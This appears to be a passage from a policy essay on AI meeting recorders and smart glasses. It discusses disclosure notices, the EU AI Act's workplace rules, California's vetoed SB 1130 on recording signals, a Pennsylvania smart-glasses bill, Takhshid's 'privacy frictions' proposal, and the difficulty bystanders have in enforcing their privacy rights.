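An AI notice and a recording notice give people different information. Bhatt's hypothetical agent, which phones its user's mother, would have to make clear that it was an AI, but that wouldn't tell her that it had read old messages about her or would keep what she said. The plaintiff in the SoundHound case heard that her call "will be recorded", but says nothing told her that an outside AI company was receiving it. A useful notice would disclose both the AI and the recording, and identify who keeps what was said.

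The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in activity logs and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. These rules probably cover a program that scores how each employee performs in meetings, but may not cover one that only writes minutes. According to Social Europe, Otter's "sentiment analytics" would presumably count as high-risk at work.

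These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. Until then, employees have to rely mainly on the GDPR and their own country's labour law.

### Making devices announce themselves

Lawmakers can instead regulate the device itself. California came close to doing this with SB 1130, which would have required wearable recorders sold from 2028 onward to have a light, sound or other signal that a reasonable person nearby would notice. The bill would also have banned disabling the signal, and required explicit consent to record people in parts of shops and offices where they reasonably expect privacy.

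Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he accepted that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response" but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and duplicated existing law. Covering watches looks more like a strength, since Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal. The existing laws that the Assembly committee lists mostly penalise certain kinds of recording after the fact, and none requires a device to signal that it is recording.

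Pennsylvania is considering a narrower bill that would require smart glasses to show a visual signal when recording video or audio (Pennsylvania House Democrats, *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*). It would also stop the glasses from identifying strangers by their biometric data. A House committee advanced the bill in October 2026.

*Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions* (Takhshid, 2024) gives the fullest argument for such rules. Privacy policies are written for customers, and companies such as Meta then ask those customers to be considerate. Takhshid wants regulators to require "privacy frictions" instead, which are tangible steps that a reasonable bystander would notice and that give them a chance to object. These frictions could differ between devices and change over time. She points to a failed 2009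 bill in Congress that would have required phone cameras to make a shutter sound.

Takhshid accepts that asking everyone for permission may be impractical, so she would treat a bystander who gets the notice and doesn't object as consenting. She compares this to software sold with its terms sealed inside the box, where the terms can bind buyers who had a chance to return it. This is the weakest part of her proposal, because refusing to be recorded can be much harder than returning software. A barista can't walk away from the counter, and people in meetings often keep quiet about a colleague's recorder. Regulators could require the notice without treating silence as consent.

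Her definition of a bystander may also be too narrow. It covers people the device is collecting information about, even if they don't realise it, but not people who are merely nearby. The customers at the counter are incidental to Lena while she types, yet their talk becomes the summary. A law would have to state clearly that they count as bystanders.

Cost is a common objection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* argues against precautionary rules. The parts would cost almost nothing for a watch that already chimes for Live Rewind. The main drawback is embarrassment, which might lead some people to use the feature less. That would be a loss to them, but at present the people around them are worse off because they don't know when they are being recorded.

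Disclosure rules are harder to write when they have to account for disability. SB 1130 exempted hearing aids and communication devices for people with impaired hearing or a communication disorder. The version the Assembly committee analysed did not mention people with memory loss, who may have just as good a reason to want a recap and to keep their condition private. Recording signals also have to reach blind people, who can't see a light, and deaf people, who can't hear a chime.

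People can also evade signal requirements. Consumer Reports told the Assembly committee that some people will disable the light on Meta's glasses for as little as $60. Penalties for tampering might raise that price, but they won't stop somebody who hides a phone in a pocket. Mandatory signals would mainly affect wearers who mean no harm and don't think to mention the device. They probably far outnumber the people who would pay to disable a light.

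### Rights that nobody knows to use

The barista can't object to a summary, ask for a copy or sue over it if he never learns it exists. Even knowing about the software may not be enough. The plaintiffs in the Google case knew about Gemini, but the court dismissed their complaint partly because they couldn't identify any personal information it had accessed.

California's fixed damages help because victims don't have to prove a financial loss. But if only one in 1,000 victims found out about an unlawful recording and won $5,000, the expected penalty would be $5 per recording, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

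A class action can partly make up for this. One person who discovers a note-taker may be able to sue on behalf of thousands who didn't, so providers face much more legal risk than someone like Lena. European data protection authorities can also investigate a company without a complaint. Neither a class action nor an investigation is likely against one person wearing a recorder in a café.

Consumer Reports also described a woman who noticed during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician assured her that they weren't recording, but she had no way to check. A rule about the product would not depend on someone like her discovering a violation, because an inspector could buy the device, switch it on and see whether people nearby noticed the signal. Newsom's veto means that California won't have such a rule in 2028 unless legislators pass another bill.
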